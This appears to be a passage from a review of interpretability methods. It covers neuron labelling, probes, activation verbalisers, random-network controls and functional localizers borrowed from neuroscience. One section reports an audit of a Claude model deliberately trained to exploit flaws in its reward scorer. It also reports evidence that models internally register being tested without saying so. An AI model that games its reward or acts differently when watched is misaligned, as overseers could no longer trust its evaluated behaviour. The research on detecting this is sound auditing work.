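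The group also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. For 5.9% of pairs, it happened in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, with the word's frequency changing in the same direction. Given the rates within each dataset, about 3% would match by chance if the two datasets had nothing in common. So BERT does seem to have some directions that mean the same thing in different kinds of text, but far fewer than a search of one dataset would suggest.

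### Testing a description on new inputs

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended checking every interpretation on several datasets. Later work has tried to build checks into the labelling itself.

In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) measured how much a neuron's label depends on which images happen to be sampled. They made 100 versions of an image dataset by drawing images at random, with repeats allowed, and ran an existing labelling method on each version. For each neuron, they kept the most frequent labels until these accounted for at least 95 of the 100 runs. The result is a list of candidate labels, and a longer list means the label depends more on the sample. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, a method called CLIP-Dissect gave varied and rather abstract labels, including "fostering" and "bibliographic".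 An older method, NetDissect, gave more concrete labels that changed less.

This would not have caught the mistake about neuron 221, because all 100 versions come from the same source. The neuron would probably look like a song-meaning neuron in nearly every resample of Quora. Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability that the list includes the right label, but the proof assumes that the right label was among the candidates. Poldrack had the same difficulty with BrainMap's categories.

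Their work on rare concepts is more worrying for anyone who wants to find deception. One of their simulations has a concept that is present in one input in a thousand and a neuron that is active on 5% of inputs. The numbers are almost those of feature 7012: the neuron is active on 90% of the inputs with the concept and 4.9% of those without it. Researchers could score this match in several ways. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the concept and the neuron agree, was the quickest to settle as the simulated dataset grew. Here it comes to 95%, which looks excellent, although, as with feature 7012 at the same base rate, fewer than 2% of the inputs that activate the neuron contain the concept. AUROC is less easily fooled by rarity, but rarity makes it harder to estimate. The error stays below

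√( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of inputs and ρ is the share of them that contain the concept. When ρ is 0.001, researchers need about 250 times as many inputs to get the same guarantee as when ρ is 0.5.

In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested labels on newly generated images instead of resampling existing ones. They first discarded neurons whose strongest responses barely exceeded their typical ones. For each remaining neuron, they took the 20 images that activated it most, sorted these into clusters, and used a vision-language model to choose labels for each cluster. Then they gave each label to an image generator and checked how often the generated pictures strongly activated the neuron. Neuron 162 of a small image classifier had two proposed labels. Pictures of "curly dense coat" activated it 98% of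 the time and pictures of "small round beards" only 26%, so the second label was probably wrong.

For ResNet-50, labels from this method activated their neurons 86% of the time, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the earlier methods. Some of the gain may come from leaving difficult neurons unnamed, which is a good way to avoid bad names. The bigger limitation is that the test estimates only P(C | X), how often the component is active when the concept is present, and a label also depends on P(C | not X). A neuron that responds to any dog would presumably pass as a "curly dense coat" neuron. Checking this would require generating images of smooth-haired dogs and woolly jumpers as well.

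Descriptions based on what activates a component also leave out what the component does. "Repeated text" would be a fair description of both an induction head and a copy-suppression head, although they have opposite effects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) proposes describing a feature by its effect on the output, and scoring every description on whether it fits the inputs and whether it fits the effect. Output-based descriptions were often more abstract versions of input-based ones, and combining the two consistently did best on both scores. Anyone who plans to steer a model with a feature needs the output-based description to predict what amplifying the feature will do.

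Language models can now do some of this testing as well as the naming, although most automatic labelling stops at a proposed name. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave agents 163 components from 84 small transformers. The researchers already knew each component's role because the networks derive from short written programs. An agent observed a component, proposed a role, designed an intervention to test the proposal, and tried again if the test failed. The best agent chose the right one of five broad roles for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. Its written descriptions did less well, and no agent scored above 0.59 out of 1 on those. Newer models would presumably do better. The stronger agents' first guesses usually fitted what they had observed, and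 they more often went wrong afterwards, with incomplete test plans, code that crashed, and hypotheses that they never settled.

### Decodable but not used

With a probe, researchers choose the property first. A successful probe does not by itself show that the network uses the property, though saying that the network "represents" it or has "a model of" it suggests so.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations, which many people took as a sign that the model has something like a map of the world. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the experiment on Pythia-160m, a small open model, and adds a control in which the probe sees only the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a transformer looks up for each token before it does any processing. This probe scored an R² of about 0.45, so it accounted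 for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Presumably nearby places appear in similar texts, so training gave their names similar embeddings.

For the control, the researchers kept these embeddings and randomised the rest of the network 100 times. Probes at the last layer still scored about 0.38. The random layers had learned nothing, so they couldn't have been using latitude to compute anything. The probes could still read latitude there because the embeddings contained it and the random layers did not erase it.

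The layers of the real model did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. So training added something to the geography in the embeddings, but less than the raw R² suggests. This still doesn't show that the model uses the coordinates when someone asks which of two cities is further north. In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues showed that probes can pick up properties that a network inherits from its embeddings and does not use for its task. To show that a network uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change.

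### Asking a language model to read the activations

Activation verbalisers are more flexible than probes, which can detect only what they were trained to detect. Researchers insert an activation from one language model, the target, into a second, the verbaliser, and prompt it with a plain-English question about what the activation contains. If this worked reliably, researchers would not need to look at top examples.

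Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether verbalisers reveal anything that isn't already in the input text. They tested two methods on six kinds of factual question used in earlier studies, such as naming a country's currency. With Llama 3 as both target and verbaliser, LIT, which trains the verbaliser, answered 64% correctly on average, and Patchscopes, which needs no training, answered 38%. The same model also got 64% when given the input text and no activations. With Ministral, another small model, text alone got 68% and beat both methods. High scores on these questions therefore don't show whether a verbaliser has read information from the target's activations.

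For a harder test, they trained the target on biographies of invented people, so that it contained information the verbaliser lacked. When the people's traits matched what their names suggested, LIT got the country of origin right 72% of the time. Accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the traits among the people before training the target. The verbaliser had evidently been predicting the country from the names. With made-up names and made-up traits, both methods scored zero on all six traits.

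Li and colleagues tested whether the activations contained the traits at all, using a further set of invented people and up to ten possible answers for each trait. A linear probe got 25% right, where chance would give 10%. The verbalisers still got none right, even after the researchers had taught LIT's verbaliser about people of the same kind. So the activations contained some information about the traits that the verbalisers' fluent descriptions missed.

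Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*) are the most developed attempt so far to do better. They use two copies of the target model. The first turns an activation h into a few paragraphs of English, and the second reconstructs the activation as ĥ from that text alone. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², the same reconstruction error as in a sparse autoencoder, which has a list of numbers in place of the text. Nobody has to supply correct explanations. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

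This requires the text to be related to the activation, since an unrelated description wouldn't help rebuild it. Li's verbalisers had no such requirement. But a good summary of the input would help too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full input would probably score well on the questions they used to track progress, so they can't use those scores to answer Li and colleagues, but they have better evidence from elsewhere.

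Some of the evidence comes from editing the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, along with a few related words, converted both texts back into activations and added the difference to the model. In about half the samples, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house". Since the edit contained the word "mouse", it might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem because its edit contains no numbers, while the result is measured in numbers. The model's instructions said that even numbers earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and the model nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added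 the resulting difference to the model, it gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when they added a random direction.

The other evidence comes from an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic had trained this model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, partly by using fake documents about an Oxford study. An auditing agent that could read the descriptions often worked out the cause of the model's odd behaviour without seeing any training data. Some descriptions named the Oxford study, which the prompts never mentioned, so those descriptions were not based on the input text alone.

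However, the model that writes the descriptions began as a copy of the one under audit. It had also been trained on the fake documents, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, so it could have supplied the Oxford study from its own training rather than from the activation, much as Li's verbalisers supplied the countries. This may not matter to an auditor, because the knowledge came from the audited model's training either way, but it matters to someone who wants to say what this particular activation represents.

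The descriptions also contain false statements about the input at a substantial rate, which more training didn't reduce. For a text about Korean history, one description cited a specific chronicle that the text never mentions. The researchers advise trusting broad themes over details, and giving more weight to claims that recur on neighbouring tokens. They could check this advice only on claims about the input, which can be compared with the text, and not on claims about the model's internal state, such as that it "believes" it is being tested.

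The researchers tested that claim with a sensible method that resembles forward inference. They collected some transcripts in which the model should be more suspicious and others in which it should be less, then checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. Descriptions mentioned a test in 4% of ordinary coding sessions and in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced any suspicion. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic tended to lower the rate. The researchers conclude that the measure can be used to compare sets of transcripts but can't determine how suspicious the model is, which seems about right.

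### Would an untrained network look the same?

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the fish where the signal was significantly related to the task. The analysis had tested many small cubes of tissue, called voxels, without correcting for the number of tests. If someone tests 10,000 voxels that contain only noise and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, about 500 will pass.

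*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this scan and applies the same idea to neural networks. An untrained network plays the role of the salmon because it has the same architecture as a trained one but has learned nothing. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and looked for activation patterns that correlated with positive or negative reviews. Several passed the 5% significance threshold. Correcting for the number of tests should remove them, as it did with the fish.

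Their harder case survives the correction. They trained probes to tell positive from negative reviews at every layer of the real BERT, using 1,000 sentences, and every layer beat guessing by a wide margin. Most papers would stop there. They then did the same with 100 randomised copies and calculated

p = (1 + k) / (1 + 100)

where k is the number of randomised copies that did at least as well as the real network. No layer of the real BERT was distinguishable from the random ones by this test. When they probed for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were.

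A probe can detect whether a review is positive from the activations of a random network. The network gives words such as "awful" and "wonderful" different activations, scrambled in the same way every time, and the probe can learn to undo enough of the scrambling to tell them apart. The probe is more or less classifying the text of the review, which the network has only scrambled.

Heap and colleagues ran the equivalent test on automatic labels. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random parameters. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote descriptions of 100 features drawn from each autoencoder and acted as judge. For the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across layers. In a further control, the researchers gave each word a new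 random embedding every time it appeared. The scores fell almost to the level of guessing, which suggests that a generous judge alone didn't produce the higher scores in the other versions.

The result does not hold everywhere. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained ones. An earlier study of one-layer transformers by Trenton Bricken and colleagues also found a clear gap, and Adam Karvonen and colleagues found a considerable advantage for trained networks on chess games. But the difference was smallest in the largest models tested, and people mostly want to use these methods on even larger models.

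Most features of a random network responded to one word or a handful of words. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if later features stand for something more abstract than a word, but it stayed low in random models. A label such as "the word 'serendipitous'" can therefore be accurate for a feature of a network that has learned nothing, and so earn a high score. Heap and colleagues raise the possibility that the autoencoder accurately describes random networks, which preserve some of the structure of their inputs.

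That is a fair defence of the autoencoder, but it doesn't justify taking a high score as a sign that training built a mechanism. If trained and random networks give high scores about equally often, a high score has a Bayes factor of about 1 for that claim. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running a random baseline and measuring how abstract the features are. For a probe, a baseline need not take much compute. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

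### What the top examples do support

Neuron 221 responded more strongly to questions about the meaning of songs than to other questions on Quora. "Most active, among Quora questions, on those that ask what a song means" is an awkward name, but the later datasets don't contradict it. Shortening it to "song neuron" would have been a mistake. Klein wanted names for brain regions to state the range of situations they cover, and here the researchers know the range exactly because they chose the text.

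A name of this kind becomes more useful as the researchers examine a wider range of inputs. For feature 7012, they could add other kinds of transcript and read passages that activate it only moderately. Even if the name still fit, they wouldn't know whether the model relies on the feature, since a component can be highly selective without the network needing it, and several different mechanisms could produce the same pattern of activity.

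Yan and colleagues give a medical example of what can go wrong when a label omits the range of images on which it was tested. A program that reads chest X-rays diagnoses pneumonia using a neuron labeled "lung opacity", but the neuron responds to markings specific to one hospital. If most of the sick patients in the test images came from that hospital, the images would support either label. With the label "lung opacity, in images from hospital A", a doctor at hospital B could at least see that nobody had tested the label on images from hospital B.

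## Names taken from contrasts between tasks

Unlike an automatic labeller, which starts with a component and finds a word that fits it, neuroscientists often start with the word. They pick a process, such as recognising faces or thinking about what someone believes, and prepare two sets of stimuli that should differ only in whether they require it. Then they look for the parts of the brain that respond more to one set than to the other. Such a pair of sets is called a functional localizer, and researchers usually name the parts they find with it after the process. Researchers now use localizers on language models too.

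### False beliefs and false photographs

The usual localizer for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and want, contrasts stories about false beliefs with stories about false photographs. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, had GPT-5 write new stories of both kinds. In one, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and goes for a run, and Mia moves them to a drawer. The question is where Tom will look first. In a control story, a transit agency changes a bus's departure to an hour later, but the old printed schedules are still in circulation. The question is what the printed schedule shows. Both questions require the reader to keep an outdated version of the facts apart from the current one, but the outdated version is a person's belief only in Tom's story.

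For each small region of a brain, or each unit of a network (here, one of the numbers that a transformer layer outputs), researchers calculate how reliably the response to belief stories exceeds the response to photograph stories:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the mean activations on the two sets, s₁² and s₂² are the variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of stories. The units with the highest t are the candidates for the name "theory of mind".

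The name is right only if the subtraction removes everything except theory of mind. But the story about the keys has people in it and the one about the bus doesn't, so a unit that responds to first names would also get a high t-value. The subtraction also assumes that thinking about a mind adds one process and leaves the others unchanged, an assumption psychologists call pure insertion. If belief stories are harder, or readers follow them more closely, other processes change too, and those changes show up in the difference.

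Better stimuli can help with the first problem. In another of Tsvilodub and colleagues' contrasts, both conditions use the same story. Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch records an offer of 1 euro, and Ben angrily rejects it. The target question is what Ben believes about the offer, and the control question is how much money Ben ends up with. Names and topic cancel out because the story is the same. However, a question about money still differs from a question about belief in more than one way.

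### The 2006 argument over localizers

Neuroscientists argued about this method in *NeuroImage* in 2006. In *A critique of functional localisers*, Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues held that a localizer is often part of a larger factorial experiment that nobody has run in full. A factorial experiment tests every combination of the things that vary. Suppose researchers locate the fusiform face area, a patch that responds more to faces than to objects, while people watch for repeated pictures. They then study the patch while people judge the ages of faces. A factorial design would include faces and objects in both tasks. Without objects in the age task, the researchers can't tell how much of the response is due to faces and how much to judging ages. Friston and colleagues concluded that localizers can be unnecessary and sometimes give a biased picture of what a region does.

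In *Divide and conquer*, Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006) defended the method mainly as a way of finding the same region in different people. Brains differ in shape, so the same coordinates can fall inside the face area in one person and beside it in another. The three researchers compared such a region to the Gulf Stream, which oceanographers find by measuring water temperature because its path moves. Laboratories can compare results once each has located the region in its own subjects. Groups in Wales and the United States, using different pictures and scanners, both found that a body-selective region responds slightly more to body parts seen from someone else's viewpoint than from one's own. A whole-brain analysis of twelve people did not detect the effect.

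Saxe and colleagues also wanted researchers to locate a region with one set of data and test it with another. They criticised what they called "voxel-sniffing", in which a researcher searches for the spot that best shows a predicted difference and then reports the difference at that spot as the result. Any noise that contributed to the spot being chosen also inflates the result.

In *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, Friston and Henson (2006) agreed that brains differ but replied that researchers can analyse each person separately without a localizer session. They called the claim that localizers increase statistical power "nonsense", because the gain comes from searching a smaller volume, which any whole-brain analysis can also do. They added that in a balanced factorial design, the contrast that locates a region is statistically independent of the other effects, so it doesn't bias tests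 of them. Their most important objection was that a separate localizer assumes that a region's selectivity stays the same when the task changes, and it often doesn't. A researcher who measures only the fusiform face area also can't learn whether the response is unique to that area. The standard contrast between faces and objects also activates occipital and superior temporal regions, yet non-experts typically say that the brain processes faces in the fusiform face area.

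Friston and Henson seem to have the stronger statistical argument. But Saxe and colleagues had never said that a localizer settles what a region does; they wrote that "a name is a tool, not a conclusion". One of their examples is the parahippocampal place area, which Russell Epstein and Nancy Kanwisher found because it responds more to scenes, including furnished rooms, than to faces or single objects. In a second experiment, they showed people furnished rooms, the same rooms empty, and the furniture rearranged at random. The empty rooms produced as strong a response as the furnished ones, so the region seemed to be responding to spatial layout. The localizer's name had given them a region to test, and the test narrowed what the name should mean.

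Some of this dispute disappears within a single neural network, where researchers can find the same unit again without a localizer and have little excuse for examining only one region. But different models have no common coordinates, so a localizer may still be useful for comparing them. Friston and Henson's point about context applies in full. Someone who locates units with two-sentence stories and then tests them on long conversations assumes that the units behave the same way in both.

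### From the language network to theory of mind

Badr AlKhamissi, Greta Tuckute and colleagues applied localizers to language models in *The LLM Language Network*. The language localizer contrasts sentences with lists of made-up words. When they ablated the small share of units that responded much more to the sentences, the models did significantly worse on language tasks. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, describe the results for reasoning as mixed. Sentences differ from made-up words in grammar, meaning and familiarity, so this localizer supports a very broad name such as "language", whereas "theory of mind" requires a much finer contrast.

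Two members of that team then took part in a larger test, reported in Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. It covered 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images. The models had between 3 and 90 billion parameters. For theory of mind, the researchers contrasted ten false-belief stories with ten false-photograph stories, all from brain research. For mathematics, they contrasted 100 hard sums, using numbers between 100 and 200, with 100 easy ones, using numbers up to 20. The mathematics contrast is a localizer for the multiple demand network, a set of brain regions that become more active in many kinds of difficult task.

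They averaged each unit's activation over the words of each prompt, ranked all the units in a model by t, and set the top 1% to zero. For comparison, they did the same with the bottom 1% and with a random 1%, which they drew 15 times for each model. They then gave the models six multiple-choice tests. Three were about what a character with a false belief would think, and used short stories, longer narratives or conversations that people join and leave. The other three covered mathematics and reasoning, two of them with images.

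If the localizers had found the right units, removing the top 1% should have done the most damage. It did not do significantly more damage than both controls on any of the six tests. On a set of 4,914 written mathematics problems, removing the bottom units did significantly more damage than removing either the top or the random ones. Jamaa and colleagues also gave the models the theory-of-mind tests after removing the units found with the sums. On all three tests, this lowered scores more than removing the units found with the belief stories.

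Jamaa and colleagues describe the bottom units as the least activated, but t can be negative, so the lowest values belong to units that respond more to the control stimuli. In the arithmetic contrast, those are the units whose responses are most skewed towards easy sums. A model's mathematics may well depend on them, which makes the result for the bottom units less surprising. The random units are a fairer control, and the top units did no better against them. A difference that isn't significant across 11 models, or across 5 on the tests with images, could still be real but small. Friston and Henson had pointed out that failing to find an effect in brain scans doesn't establish its absence.

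The ranking is a problem when there are only ten stories of each kind. The top 1% always contains 1% of the units, whether or not any unit distinguishes beliefs from photographs. With two groups of ten, about one unit in a hundred would have a t above 2.55 by chance. In a model with 100,000 units, that would be about 1,000 units, enough to fill the "theory-of-mind" set. The arithmetic contrast had ten times as many stimuli, so its ranking was probably more reliable. The contrast may also have picked out units that help with hard problems in general, which would explain why removing them hurt theory-of-mind performance. In that case, "arithmetic" would be the wrong name for them.

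Jamaa and colleagues suggest using more varied stimuli and keeping only the units selected in several contrasts. They also suggest looking inside the layers instead of only at the outputs.

### Better contrasts and a better ranking

Tsvilodub and colleagues made several of these improvements. They used four sets of contrasts from brain research, covering false beliefs, communication, economic games and moral intent, with 100 stories for each condition and 1,400 in all. They combined these into eight localizers. They selected only units with a statistically significant preference, so a localizer could return fewer than 1% of the units. Three of the localizers required a unit to prefer every target condition to every control condition. In the false-belief set, the controls included plain descriptions of people, so a unit that responded to people in general should have failed this requirement.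 The control ablation removed an equal number of units with t close to zero, which avoids the problem with Jamaa and colleagues' bottom units.

They wanted to know whether models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which means understanding what a speaker implies beyond the literal words. Across 48 models, scores on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. They then ran ablations on 20 models. Averaged over all models and localizers, removing the selected units lowered scores on both kinds of task more than removing the control units did. Scores on two general language benchmarks did not clearly fall. This is some of the best evidence so far that a theory-of-mind localizer can find units that matter for theory of mind.

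The difference from the control was small, however. On the scale of their statistical model, removing the selected units lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25, only 0.06 more than the control ablation did. For pragmatics, the drop was 0.30, which was 0.07 more than the control. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from removing that many units, regardless of which ones. Taken separately, only three of the eight localizers had a larger effect than the control, and one of those only marginally. The localizers based on communication were not among the three, although one would expect them to be the most relevant to pragmatics. In some of the models, units from the communication contrast were mostly in the last layers, while units from the false-belief contrast were in the middle and later ones. If the location of "the theory-of-mind network" depends on the choice of stories, researchers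 should probably specify the stories in the name.

Removing the selected units also hurt performance on entity tracking about as much as on theory of mind. Entity-tracking tests measure whether a model can work out where things are after a series of changes, and they don't involve anyone's beliefs. Working out where Tom will look includes keeping track of the keys in the bowl and the drawer, so the units may do that tracking. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that theory of mind and pragmatics may both rely on shared entity tracking. If so, "entity tracking" might be the better name for some of these units.

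Han and colleagues changed how they ranked the components. They used 46 tasks in four domains, each made up of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two problems by how strongly the answer depended on that neuron. The product estimates how much the neuron contributes to the change of answer. A neuron with a very high t can still score zero if nothing later in the network uses it.

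They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and replaced their activations with those from the alternative version of each problem, then measured accuracy on a different task. The averages over six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters were:

| Domain of the neurons | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
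| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This result is much clearer than any from the localizers, and testing on a different task rules out the circularity that Saxe and colleagues warned about. Setting the neurons to zero and setting them to their average gave similar results. But tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, so the neurons might respond to subject matter instead of carrying out the reasoning. Han and colleagues partly checked this by repeating the analysis on GPT-2, an old model that can represent the words but can't do the reasoning tasks. They found a division between language and everything else, but none among the three kinds of reasoning. GPT-2 is weaker in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. Social reasoning, the domain closest to theory of mind, also had the smallest effect, so "social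 reasoning neurons" is the least well supported of the four names.

### Face units

Localizers have done better with faces. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, fine-tuned a model that processes images, sound and text so that its units lie on a flat sheet and neighbouring units respond alike. They gave it no brain data or category labels. When they contrasted faces with objects, as neuroscientists do to find the fusiform face area, they found a cluster of 339 face-selective units. Across ten kinds of stimulus, the cluster's pattern of responses correlated at 0.88 with that of the human face area.

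They then tested the cluster by activating and suppressing it. For each category, they computed a direction in activation space by subtracting the units' average response to everything else from their average response to that category. Adding the face direction to 15% of the face-selective units made the model report a face for nearly every image, whatever it showed. Doing the same with the units for bodies, scenes or objects had much weaker effects. Subtracting the face direction from the top 10% of face-selective units reduced accuracy on faces to near zero but mostly did not affect accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units for those other categories left face identification almost intact.

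Suppressing a cluster that responded to skin, or to people in general, should have affected the results for bodies as well, so these comparisons rule out some obvious alternatives. The suppression pushed the units' activity towards what it would be for something other than a face, rather than silencing them. The experiment therefore shows that the model relies on these units to tell whether an image shows a face, but not how the units do this. "Face-selective region that the model uses to classify images as faces" is a well-supported and fairly modest name.

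The units' preference for faces was also modest. AlKhamissi and colleagues report a d′ of 0.36, meaning that the average response to faces was higher by about a third of a standard deviation. Reverse inference from one of these units being active would therefore give only weak evidence that the model had been shown a face, even though suppressing the group destroys the model's ability to recognise one.

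The same model has a cluster that responds more strongly to false-belief questions than to false-photograph questions, but its d′ is only 0.15, compared with 1.39 for the language cluster. AlKhamissi and colleagues drove or suppressed only the visual clusters, so the success with faces doesn't carry over to theory of mind. One likely reason for the difference is that researchers can see whether a picture contains a face, and can easily find pictures that don't, but can't see whether a model solves a false-belief story by representing Tom's belief or by tracking the keys.

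### Naming everything at once

Some researchers give cognitive names to parts throughout a model. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* sorts sparse autoencoder features into groups, called parcels, that respond to similar questions and answers. A small Gemma model had 270 parcels. The researchers gave a language model keywords and up to 50 of the most strongly activating examples for each parcel, and it wrote a name and a description. The names include "Veracity-Check Module", "Legal-Moral Evaluation" and "Privacy and Refusal Engine". The researchers then linked the parcels to 45 capabilities, such as causal reasoning.

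The names were validated more thoroughly than in most labelling projects. In one test, a language model used the descriptions to predict which parcels would be most active on new examples, and its predictions beat those based on random groups, neurons or keywords alone. This supports the descriptions as accounts of what activates a parcel, but a parcel that responds to questions about whether something is true would pass the test even if it did no checking.

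They also strengthened each parcel and measured whether the model's answers became more similar to the parcel's description, as judged by an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. They scored each example at whichever strength gave the highest similarity and left out examples where the text didn't change. If strengthening a "Geographic Retrieval" parcel makes a model write more about countries, the similarity rises. That is good evidence that the parcel affects how much the model writes about geography, but the name describes an operation, retrieving facts, and a model can mention countries without retrieving anything correctly.

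To test the links between parcels and capabilities, the researchers suppressed parcels and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. Suppressing strongly linked parcels caused larger drops than suppressing unrelated ones. However, the researchers had chosen the links partly by steering the parcels and measuring the change in that probability on the same capability's datasets. The later drops therefore partly repeat the evidence used to choose the links, much as in voxel-sniffing. Half the weight in the final link score came from how similar the parcel's description was to the capability's, so a parcel with "reasoning" in its description already had a better chance of being linked to reasoning before anyone measured its effects.

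The map is still useful. A classifier based on it detected hallucinated answers from a larger Gemma model with an average AUROC of 0.84, and adjusting a few parcels raised the small model's rate of refusing harmful requests on one benchmark from 38.3% to 98.6%. But the classifier takes activations as input, so it would work equally well if the parcels were numbered instead of named, as McDermott recommended.

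Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, named attention heads instead. They had GPT-4o break 570 questions into 3,402 smaller ones and label each with one of eight functions, such as retrieval (finding information in the text), knowledge recall, mathematical calculation or decision-making, and people checked the labels. The researchers then trained a probe to predict the function from the heads' activations and called the heads that contributed most to its predictions "cognitive heads". The names are therefore based initially on whether a function can be decoded from the activations. A head could be named for calculation because it responds to the numbers in calculation questions, even if it does not help calculate.

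To test the names, Ma and colleagues reduced the chosen heads' outputs to almost nothing. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on retrieval was 8% with the retrieval heads suppressed, compared with 85% with the same number of random heads suppressed. But "accuracy" here means the share of outputs that stayed similar to what the model wrote before the intervention, by any of three measures of textual similarity. A model could therefore lose points by correcting a wrong answer as well as by becoming incoherent. The large drop shows that these heads strongly affect what the model writes, but it is much weaker evidence of which function they perform.

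Random heads are also a weak control, because removing heads that matter for everything would do more damage than removing random ones, whichever function was tested. Ma and colleagues ran a harder comparison for two functions. They tested recall without the retrieval heads, and retrieval without the recall heads. In Qwen3-8B the results fit the names, since recall accuracy was 30% without the recall heads, 58% without the retrieval heads and 54% without random heads. In the Llama model, recall accuracy was 38% without the recall heads and 33% without the retrieval heads, so the "retrieval" heads mattered at least as much for recall by this measure. COMET, another score that compares texts, gave the opposite order. The Llama accuracy figures don't support Ma and colleagues' claim that removing the matching heads always does much more damage.

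They measured correct answers in a separate experiment on 100 school mathematics problems. Without its calculation heads, the Llama model's score fell from 82% to 38%. In one example of the same intervention, a model solving a pair of equations still wrote a sensible plan to eliminate one of the unknowns, but gave 4 times 27 as 100. That looks like a specific failure of arithmetic, which would justify the name if it were typical. The experiment on the 100 problems has no comparison with random heads or with the heads for another function, so the fall in the score alone doesn't show whether such errors are typical.

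## Names taken from what breaks when a component is removed

The psychologist Richard Gregory used the example of a radio to warn his colleagues about lesion studies. Removing a resistor from a radio can make it howl, but that doesn't mean the resistor's function was to suppress howling. The howl is what the rest of the radio does without the resistor. The resistor may have held a voltage steady, for example, and without it an amplifier began to amplify its own output.

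When researchers ablate part of a network and name it after the ability that disappears, they draw the kind of conclusion Gregory rejected. For example, suppressing a model's "calculation heads" ruins its arithmetic. The name may be a good one, but the arithmetic would also suffer if those heads did something more general that arithmetic needs.

Since the nineteenth century, neuroscientists have inferred what brain regions do from the effects of damage. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes the case of H.M., who lost the ability to form new memories after surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus. From studies of him by Brenda Milner and colleagues, scientists inferred that the hippocampus plays a crucial role in acquiring memories. This is stronger evidence than a brain scan because the damage caused the deficit, but nobody can be sure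 that a patient's brain was normal before the injury. Interpretability researchers avoid that problem by comparing a damaged network with an intact copy, but they still face the problem Gregory described.

### 3,510 transistors and three games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a device that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip found in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game still started.

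Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. A researcher following the usual procedure might call a transistor that was necessary only for Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this reading "grossly misleading", because the transistors belong to simple circuits such as adders and none is specialised for any game.

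The experimenters had the kind of access neuroscientists want. They knew how every transistor was connected, could record the voltage on every wire, and could remove one transistor without touching its neighbours. The chip also behaves the same way every time. But they tested only whether each game would start, which depends on many different operations. Suppose a transistor is part of the circuit for an instruction that Donkey Kong uses while loading and the other two games don't. It would look like a Donkey Kong transistor until somebody tested a fourth game that used the same instruction. More detailed recordings of the original three games wouldn't correct the mistake.

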